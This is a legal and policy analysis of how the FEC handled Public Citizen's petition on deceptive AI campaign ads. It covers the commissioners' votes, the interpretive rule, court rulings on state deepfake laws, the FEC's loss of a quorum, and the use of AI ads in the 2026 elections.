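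Clearer drafting can fix a vague law, but even a clear law can violate the First Amendment if it restricts too much speech. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out political speech for its content, so the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The IFS letter to the FEC warned about chilling protected speech but did not develop this argument. Cooksey developed it in the last part of his September 2024 statement.

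Cooksey argued that free speech principles do not change when a new medium appears, and that it makes no constitutional difference whether a machine generated the speech. He also saw AI as good for democracy because it lets people without professional staff or equipment make good ads cheaply. A ban on deliberately deceptive AI ads would restrict campaign speech because of its content. He expected a court to strike it down because less restrictive alternatives were available, and he cited a passage from *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) that describes disclosure as one.

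That citation partly supports Public Citizen's rule, which was already close to a disclosure requirement because it exempted labeled fakes. A court could still object to forcing campaigns to carry the label, but on different grounds than it would object to a ban.

Cooksey also wrote that his argument would hold "even if" the FEC kept the rule tightly within the terms of part (a). Taken literally, this goes too far, because a rule that forbids only what the statute already forbids restricts no additional speech. His argument would then also count against part (a) itself, which he agreed covers some AI fakes. The argument is more persuasive against the wider reading that Public Citizen wanted.

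By contrast, the Campaign Legal Center and Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, argued that a rule against fraudulent electoral communications would enhance First Amendment values, according to a summary in The Regulatory Review. That is a reason to think the government's interest is compelling, but it does not show that the rule was narrow enough.

### Court rulings on state deepfake laws

Since Cooksey wrote, federal judges have ruled against three state laws that partly resemble the proposed rule, though each law was broader in important ways.

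| | Whom it binds | Harm at issue | Treatment of satire | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Citizen's rule | Federal candidates and their agents | Damage to the candidate or party depicted | Exempt without a label | FEC declined to open a rulemaking |
| California | Most speakers, with lighter duties for some | Likely harm to a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or to confidence in an election | Exempt only with a label | Struck down, August 2025 |
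| Hawaii | Any person, with exceptions for many broadcasters and online services | Risk to a candidate's reputation or prospects, or of changing how people vote | No exemption | Struck down, January 2026 |
| Montana | Anyone who sponsors or distributes the ad | Intent to injure a candidate's or party's reputation, or otherwise deceive voters | Exempt | Blocked for two plaintiffs, September 2026 |

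The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California gave the fullest reasoning in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). Judge John Mendez agreed that deepfakes endanger elections and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them, but found that the state had not shown that narrower measures would fail. He mentioned fact-checking and public education as alternatives. He also suggested that California could limit its law to lies about the time, place or manner of voting, or allow suits only by candidates who had actually been harmed, instead of by anyone who received a deceptive item. Mendez also held the law unconstitutionally vague.

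California's label requirement for satire was also a problem. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reported Mendez's view that the law both censored and compelled speech. This supports the IFS complaint about labels, although Public Citizen would have let parodists omit them.

Hawaii's law was harsher. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026) describes criminal penalties for anyone who distributed a deceptive fake in reckless disregard of the risk to a candidate. A speaker could avoid the penalties by adding a label, which on a video had to stay visible throughout and be as large as any other text. Judge Shanlyn Park called the law "unconstitutionally vague", according to Legal Insurrection's *Babylon Bee Defeats Hawaii Law That Forbids Political Satire* (2026). This ruling is the most direct support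 for the IFS argument, since "harming the reputation or electoral prospects" of a candidate is close in meaning to "damaging". But unlike part (a), Hawaii's law did not require fraud, and a careless private citizen could have broken it.

Montana's law was the closest to Public Citizen's proposal. It exempted satire, and MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) explains that it allowed labeled deepfakes in the 60 days before an election. It was broader than the proposal because it covered people who should have known that an item was a deepfake, and because an intent to injure a candidate's reputation was enough, even without an intent to deceive.

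On 16 September 2026, Judge Susan Watters issued a preliminary injunction barring Montana from enforcing its AI campaign ad law against the committee behind the pride-flag mailers and its treasurer, Dan Bartel. The committee planned more AI ads for the general election, and Watters found its fear of enforcement legitimate, as Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* reports that she concluded the law probably fails strict scrutiny. The plaintiffs had also argued that the law was vague, but her ruling rested on the First Amendment, so it supports Cooksey more than IFS.

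Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court refused in February to suspend Minnesota's law during a lawsuit against it. The court refused because the legislator challenging the law had waited 16 months to ask, a delay that has no bearing on whether the law is constitutional.

Public Citizen's rule would have avoided several of the defects that the judges found, because it bound only candidates and their agents, required deliberate deception and created no private right to sue. But part of the California reasoning would apply to it too. Mendez objected that the state punished fakes that hurt a candidate while allowing fakes that flattered one, and the word "damaging" in part (a) draws the same distinction. He also rejected California's comparison of its law to fraud, because fraud ordinarily requires not only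 intent to deceive but also that somebody relied on the lie and was harmed by it. Part (a) requires no proof of reliance or harm either, so Public Citizen could not have defended its rule just by arguing that the First Amendment does not protect fraud.

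## What the FEC decided and how it worked in the 2026 elections

The FEC never adopted Public Citizen's proposal, so no court has had to rule on it. In September 2024, five of the six commissioners voted for a compromise that rejected the petition without deciding whether part (a) covers fakes of an opponent. Within eight months, the FEC had too few members to decide that question in an enforcement case either.

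### From the August draft to the September votes

The three Republicans, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor (2024), acted first. On 8 August they proposed in *REG 2023-02 (Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads)* that the FEC refuse the petition. FEC regulations list five considerations for commissioners: the agency's legal authority, policy, whether to proceed case by case instead, whether Congress should change the statute, and the agency's resources. The Republicans counted all five against Public Citizen, but put the lack of authority first. They wrote that fakes of an opponent go "well beyond the statute".

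The draft had three backers and needed one more vote, which Weintraub was not going to provide. She told Axios (2024) that the FEC's authority was "limited, but it's not nonexistent", and that it should hold a rulemaking. Dara Lindenbaum, another Democrat, was more likely to support the draft. Roll Call's *FEC deadlocks on whether to govern deepfake campaign ads* (2023) reported that in June 2023 she said she agreed with Dickerson that the FEC lacked jurisdiction. She still voted to seek comments because she thought they would help policymakers.

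Lindenbaum chose to negotiate. On 28 August she and Cooksey announced that they were working toward a "consensus resolution" (Bloomberg Law, *US Election Officials to Decide on Rules for AI-Created Ads*, 2024). The commissioners then postponed the Republican draft for a second time.

On 10 September, Democrats Shana Broussard and Lindenbaum and Republicans Dickerson and Trainor offered a compromise. They put forward a draft interpretive rule in *REG 2023-02 (Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads)* (Broussard, Dickerson and colleagues, 2024) and sponsored a new notice refusing the petition. Together they already had the four votes they needed. Their notice left out the finding that the FEC lacked authority.

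The agenda for the FEC's *September 19, 2024 open meeting* (2024) includes both versions of the refusal. Torchinsky and Roberts (2024), in *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, report that the commissioners voted 3-1 that day, with two abstentions, on whether to make a rule about deepfakes, and then approved the compromise notice and the interpretive rule, each by 5-1.

The 3-1 vote was probably on the Republican draft, with the three Republicans in favor, Weintraub against, and Lindenbaum and Broussard abstaining. If so, the motion failed, because any official action needs four votes, and the FEC came within one vote of formally declaring that it had no authority. Torchinsky and Roberts, whose law firm Holtzman Vogel had questioned the FEC's authority in its own comment, describe the vote as the FEC's refusal to act, but that would also have needed four votes.

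Bloomberg Law's *AI-Created Political Ad Use Limited by Decades-Old Law, FEC Says* (2024) reported that Weintraub cast the only vote against the statement that the law is technology neutral. She was almost certainly also the lone dissenter on the notice, since she supported the petition. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of the statement she issued that day, she was alarmed by the spread of deepfakes and thought the FEC could have finished a rule before the November 2024 election if it had moved faster.

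She accepted that the statute limited what the FEC could do, but thought the agency could still do something useful. A rule could have explained how to recognize a fraudulent misrepresentation, what effect a disclaimer has, and whether a deepfake must be "deliberately deceptive" to break the law. These questions are well suited to a rule because the old enforcement cases had left campaigns to guess at the answers.

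### The notice and the interpretive rule

The FEC formally answered Public Citizen in its notice of disposition. The FEC reasoned that section 30124 is "technology neutral" and already applies to every means of committing "the specified fraud", including AI. It therefore decided not to open a rulemaking "at this time" and promised to apply the section to particular technologies case by case.

This reasoning answers only part of the petition. Public Citizen wanted the FEC to confirm that the law covers AI, but it mainly wanted to know whether a campaign commits fraud under that law by fabricating an opponent's words. A statute can apply equally to forged letters and synthetic video without covering invented speech in either.

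The interpretive rule took effect when it appeared in the Federal Register on 26 September. The FEC said there that a person can commit fraudulent misrepresentation through AI-assisted media, forged signatures, altered documents, false statements "or any other means". The rule is guidance about how the FEC intends to proceed. It doesn't bind the agency or the public and creates no rights or duties, so a later majority could adopt either reading of part (a) without repealing it.

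The FEC came close to choosing between the readings when it wrote that the legal question is whether someone "fraudulently holds himself or herself out" as acting for or on behalf of another candidate or party. That wording favors IFS, since an impersonator holds himself out as another campaign's representative. But it is too general to settle the question. The commissioners did not say that a campaign can never do this by attributing invented words to its opponent, and elsewhere in the rule they quoted the full statutory phrase, which includes "speaking" and "writing".

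The FEC's decision confirmed that using AI was no defense for conduct that was already illegal, but few people had argued that it was. The decision therefore gave campaign lawyers little new guidance on whether a deepfake of an opponent was legal.

### Three accounts of the same decision

Cooksey presented the outcome as a refusal to regulate. At the meeting he stressed that the interpretive rule contained no new prohibition, and he warned reporters not to misinterpret it. His written concurrence kept the argument about authority that the compromise notice had dropped, but a concurrence gives only one commissioner's reasons.

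In *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule*, Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024) called the rule an "important and bipartisan step" that brought "sought-after clarity" before the election, but also a small piece of a larger puzzle. They looked to Congress for fuller legislation and noted that more than a dozen states had already passed laws on AI in campaign ads that year. They also pointed out that foreign adversaries and other rogue actors were unlikely to obey a labeling requirement, so voters would also need better digital literacy and reliable information.

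Their hope for Congress was optimistic. The week of the vote, Representatives Adam Schiff and Brian Fitzpatrick introduced another bipartisan bill on AI in political ads, and both admitted it was unlikely to pass, according to Common Dreams' *'Spineless': Democracy Watchdog Condemns FEC Refusal to Act on Election Deepfakes*.

Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, said in the group's *FEC’s Spineless ‘Compromise’ Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable* that the draft interpretive rule resolved "a question that was never in doubt". He said that because the draft left the status of deepfakes undecided, Public Citizen would ask the FEC to find violations when suitable examples appeared. On the day of the vote, he called the result a "compromised position" in the group's *FEC Inaction Betrays its Mission, Leaves Elections Vulnerable*.

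Weissman's description of the legal effect is the most accurate of the three. Lindenbaum and Broussard overstated the clarity, because the petitioners had asked about fakes of opponents and got no answer. The commissioners probably left that question open so that they could reach agreement. Four of them, including Lindenbaum, had at some point expressed doubt about the FEC's authority, but they did not join in saying so on the agency's behalf.

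### Cooksey's case for waiting

Cooksey also argued that a rule would have been premature even if the FEC had the power to make one. He wrote that the agency had no technical expertise in AI and little evidence to work from, because federal campaigns had barely used the technology. By September 2024, the FEC had considered no enforcement cases or advisory opinions involving AI. An advisory opinion is the FEC's formal answer to someone who asks whether a planned activity is legal.

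Cooksey thought the dangers were still mostly theoretical and private companies were already dealing with them. He pointed to watermarks, AI detectors and the Content Authenticity Initiative, a project with nearly 2,000 members that lets people check whether AI was used to make an image. He also worried that a badly designed rule would most burden the campaigns that could least afford to comply.

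The point about expertise is weak. Public Citizen had asked how a 1976 fraud provision applies to fabricated speech, not for technical standards, and interpreting that provision is the FEC's job. Cooksey said the agency was "presently unprepared to answer" questions such as where to draw the line between misrepresentation and parody, but the FEC would face the same question in an enforcement case.

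His better point was about evidence, that an agency can learn from a few real disputes which distinctions matter before it writes a rule for everyone. But this argument for deciding cases works only if the agency is able to decide them.

Cooksey used an example from 1950 to show that doctored media were not new. Staff of Senator Joseph McCarthy had circulated a composite photograph that seemed to show Senator Millard Tydings talking with Earl Browder, a former leader of the American Communist Party. People quickly recognized it as a fake, but Tydings still lost his seat. The photograph may not have caused his defeat, but the example is poor evidence that exposing a fake undoes its effects.

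Cooksey also didn't want another agency to step in. In June 2024 he told the FCC that its planned rule on AI in broadcast ads would infringe on the FEC's jurisdiction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy*. Three days later, Weintraub wrote to the FCC that it could contribute expertise in telecommunications. Cooksey's positions are consistent, since an agency can be responsible for federal campaign ads without having the power to ban a particular kind, but together they would have meant no new federal rule on AI in those ads.

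### How much the Institute influenced the outcome

IFS got the result it asked for, but the record suggests its letter played only a small part. Dickerson had made the main statutory argument against the first petition in June 2023, seven months before IFS wrote. The Republican National Committee developed that argument in its October 2023 comment. Using the images of Trump hugging Fauci, it argued that the DeSantis campaign had not violated FECA if it never claimed to act for Trump's campaign.

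A footnote in the Republicans' August draft lists IFS, after the Republican National Committee and Holtzman Vogel, among the commenters who had stressed the narrow reach of section 30124. The notice the FEC adopted in September names no commenters, makes no finding about authority and does not mention defamation.

The letter appears most clearly in Cooksey's concurrence. In a footnote, he quoted IFS's statement that the FEC "has no statutory authority for regulating defamation", and in the main text he wrote that fakes of an opponent are "more akin to defamation". The defamation argument was the part of the letter that added most to what others had already told the FEC. But Cooksey used it to support his reading of the statute, and he had also opposed the petition on other grounds.

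IFS's argument about vagueness had less influence. Cooksey cited the Republican National Committee and the George Mason law clinic for constitutional concerns, and he relied on strict scrutiny rather than the uncertain meaning of "damaging".

### Enforcement without a quorum

The FEC needed four commissioners to vote on cases before it could keep its promise to proceed case by case. Cooksey, Weintraub and Dickerson had all left by the end of April 2025, and the FEC lost its quorum on 30 April. It did not regain one before the November 2026 elections. Its staff could still receive complaints, but the agency could not open an investigation, penalize a campaign or issue an advisory opinion on a planned deepfake.

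No complaint or advisory opinion applying section 30124 to AI appears to have become public, whether from Public Citizen or anyone else. The FEC keeps pending cases confidential, so an unannounced complaint may exist. But after the September votes, the commissioners had only about seven months to rule on one before the FEC lost its quorum. The 2024 interpretive rule is the only entry on AI in the FEC's *Policy and other guidance*.

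Under FECA, a complainant who has waited 120 days without a decision can sue the FEC. If a court finds the delay unlawful and the FEC still does not act within 30 days, the complainant can sue the alleged violator directly.

Senate Majority PAC, a Democratic super PAC, took the first step of this process in a dispute unrelated to AI. In August 2025 it accused the National Republican Senatorial Committee of misusing money from accounts set aside for legal proceedings and a headquarters. The FEC (2026) reported that the PAC sued on 5 February 2026 over the agency's failure to act. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the PAC asks the court for an order against the FEC.

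A candidate targeted by a deepfake could try the same route, and a judge might then have to choose between the two readings of part (a). But the minimum wait of 120 days makes this route useless against a fake released in October.

As of 7 December 2026, the Senate had not yet voted on Stow and Woodson, the two nominees in Greenwood's report. Confirming both would give the FEC only the four members it needs to make decisions, so every decision would have to be unanimous. The commissioners could still consider ads from the 2026 campaign, because the government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty.

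### AI ads and legal threats in 2026

Cooksey's description of AI as rare in federal campaigns was soon out of date. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found that sponsors had spent $137 million on 220 AI-generated ads through 11 October 2026, according to Raw Story's *‘Want some crack?’* (2026). *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, November 2026) cited Poynter's count of $187 million for the midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. About 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with Republicans.

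More than 70% of the ads did not tell viewers that they contained AI-generated material, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (October 2026). Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) also reported, from the Wesleyan data, that most of the ads had no disclosure. Most sponsors evidently did not label their ads despite the companies' voluntary efforts, which Cooksey had praised.

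These figures do not show how many ads Public Citizen's rule would have stopped. The Wesleyan count includes ads that used AI as a cheap substitute for stock footage and deepfakes such as a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. A synthetic crowd or factory would not have needed a label under the rule. Outside groups also paid for some of the ads, and part (a) does not bind them. The figures do show that by 2026 the FEC would have had plenty of ads to consider in the cases it had promised to decide.

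Without a working FEC, candidates relied on lawyers' letters and state law. The best-documented example is the warning letter Rebecca Cooke sent to Derrick Van Orden over a deepfake in which she appeared to welcome corruption. Chris Walker (2026) reported in *Dem Candidate Sends “Cease and Desist” Order to Republican Over Deepfake Ads* that Cooke said the deepfakes "undermine our democratic process". A campaign can send such a letter within hours, faster than the FEC usually acts. But the letter only threatens legal action, and Van Orden responded to Cooke's with mockery.

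The dispute then went to a state regulator. Focal News' *Wisconsin ethics panel receives complaint over AI image* (2026) reported on 23 October that an Eau Claire resident had accused Van Orden of breaking Wisconsin's AI disclosure law with a campaign ad that included an image of Cooke. The FEC could have chosen between the two readings in a case about Van Orden's earlier fake, because part (a) bound him as a federal candidate and the fake attributed invented words to his opponent. The Wisconsin complaint could not lead to that choice, because it concerned only whether the ad broke the state's disclosure law.
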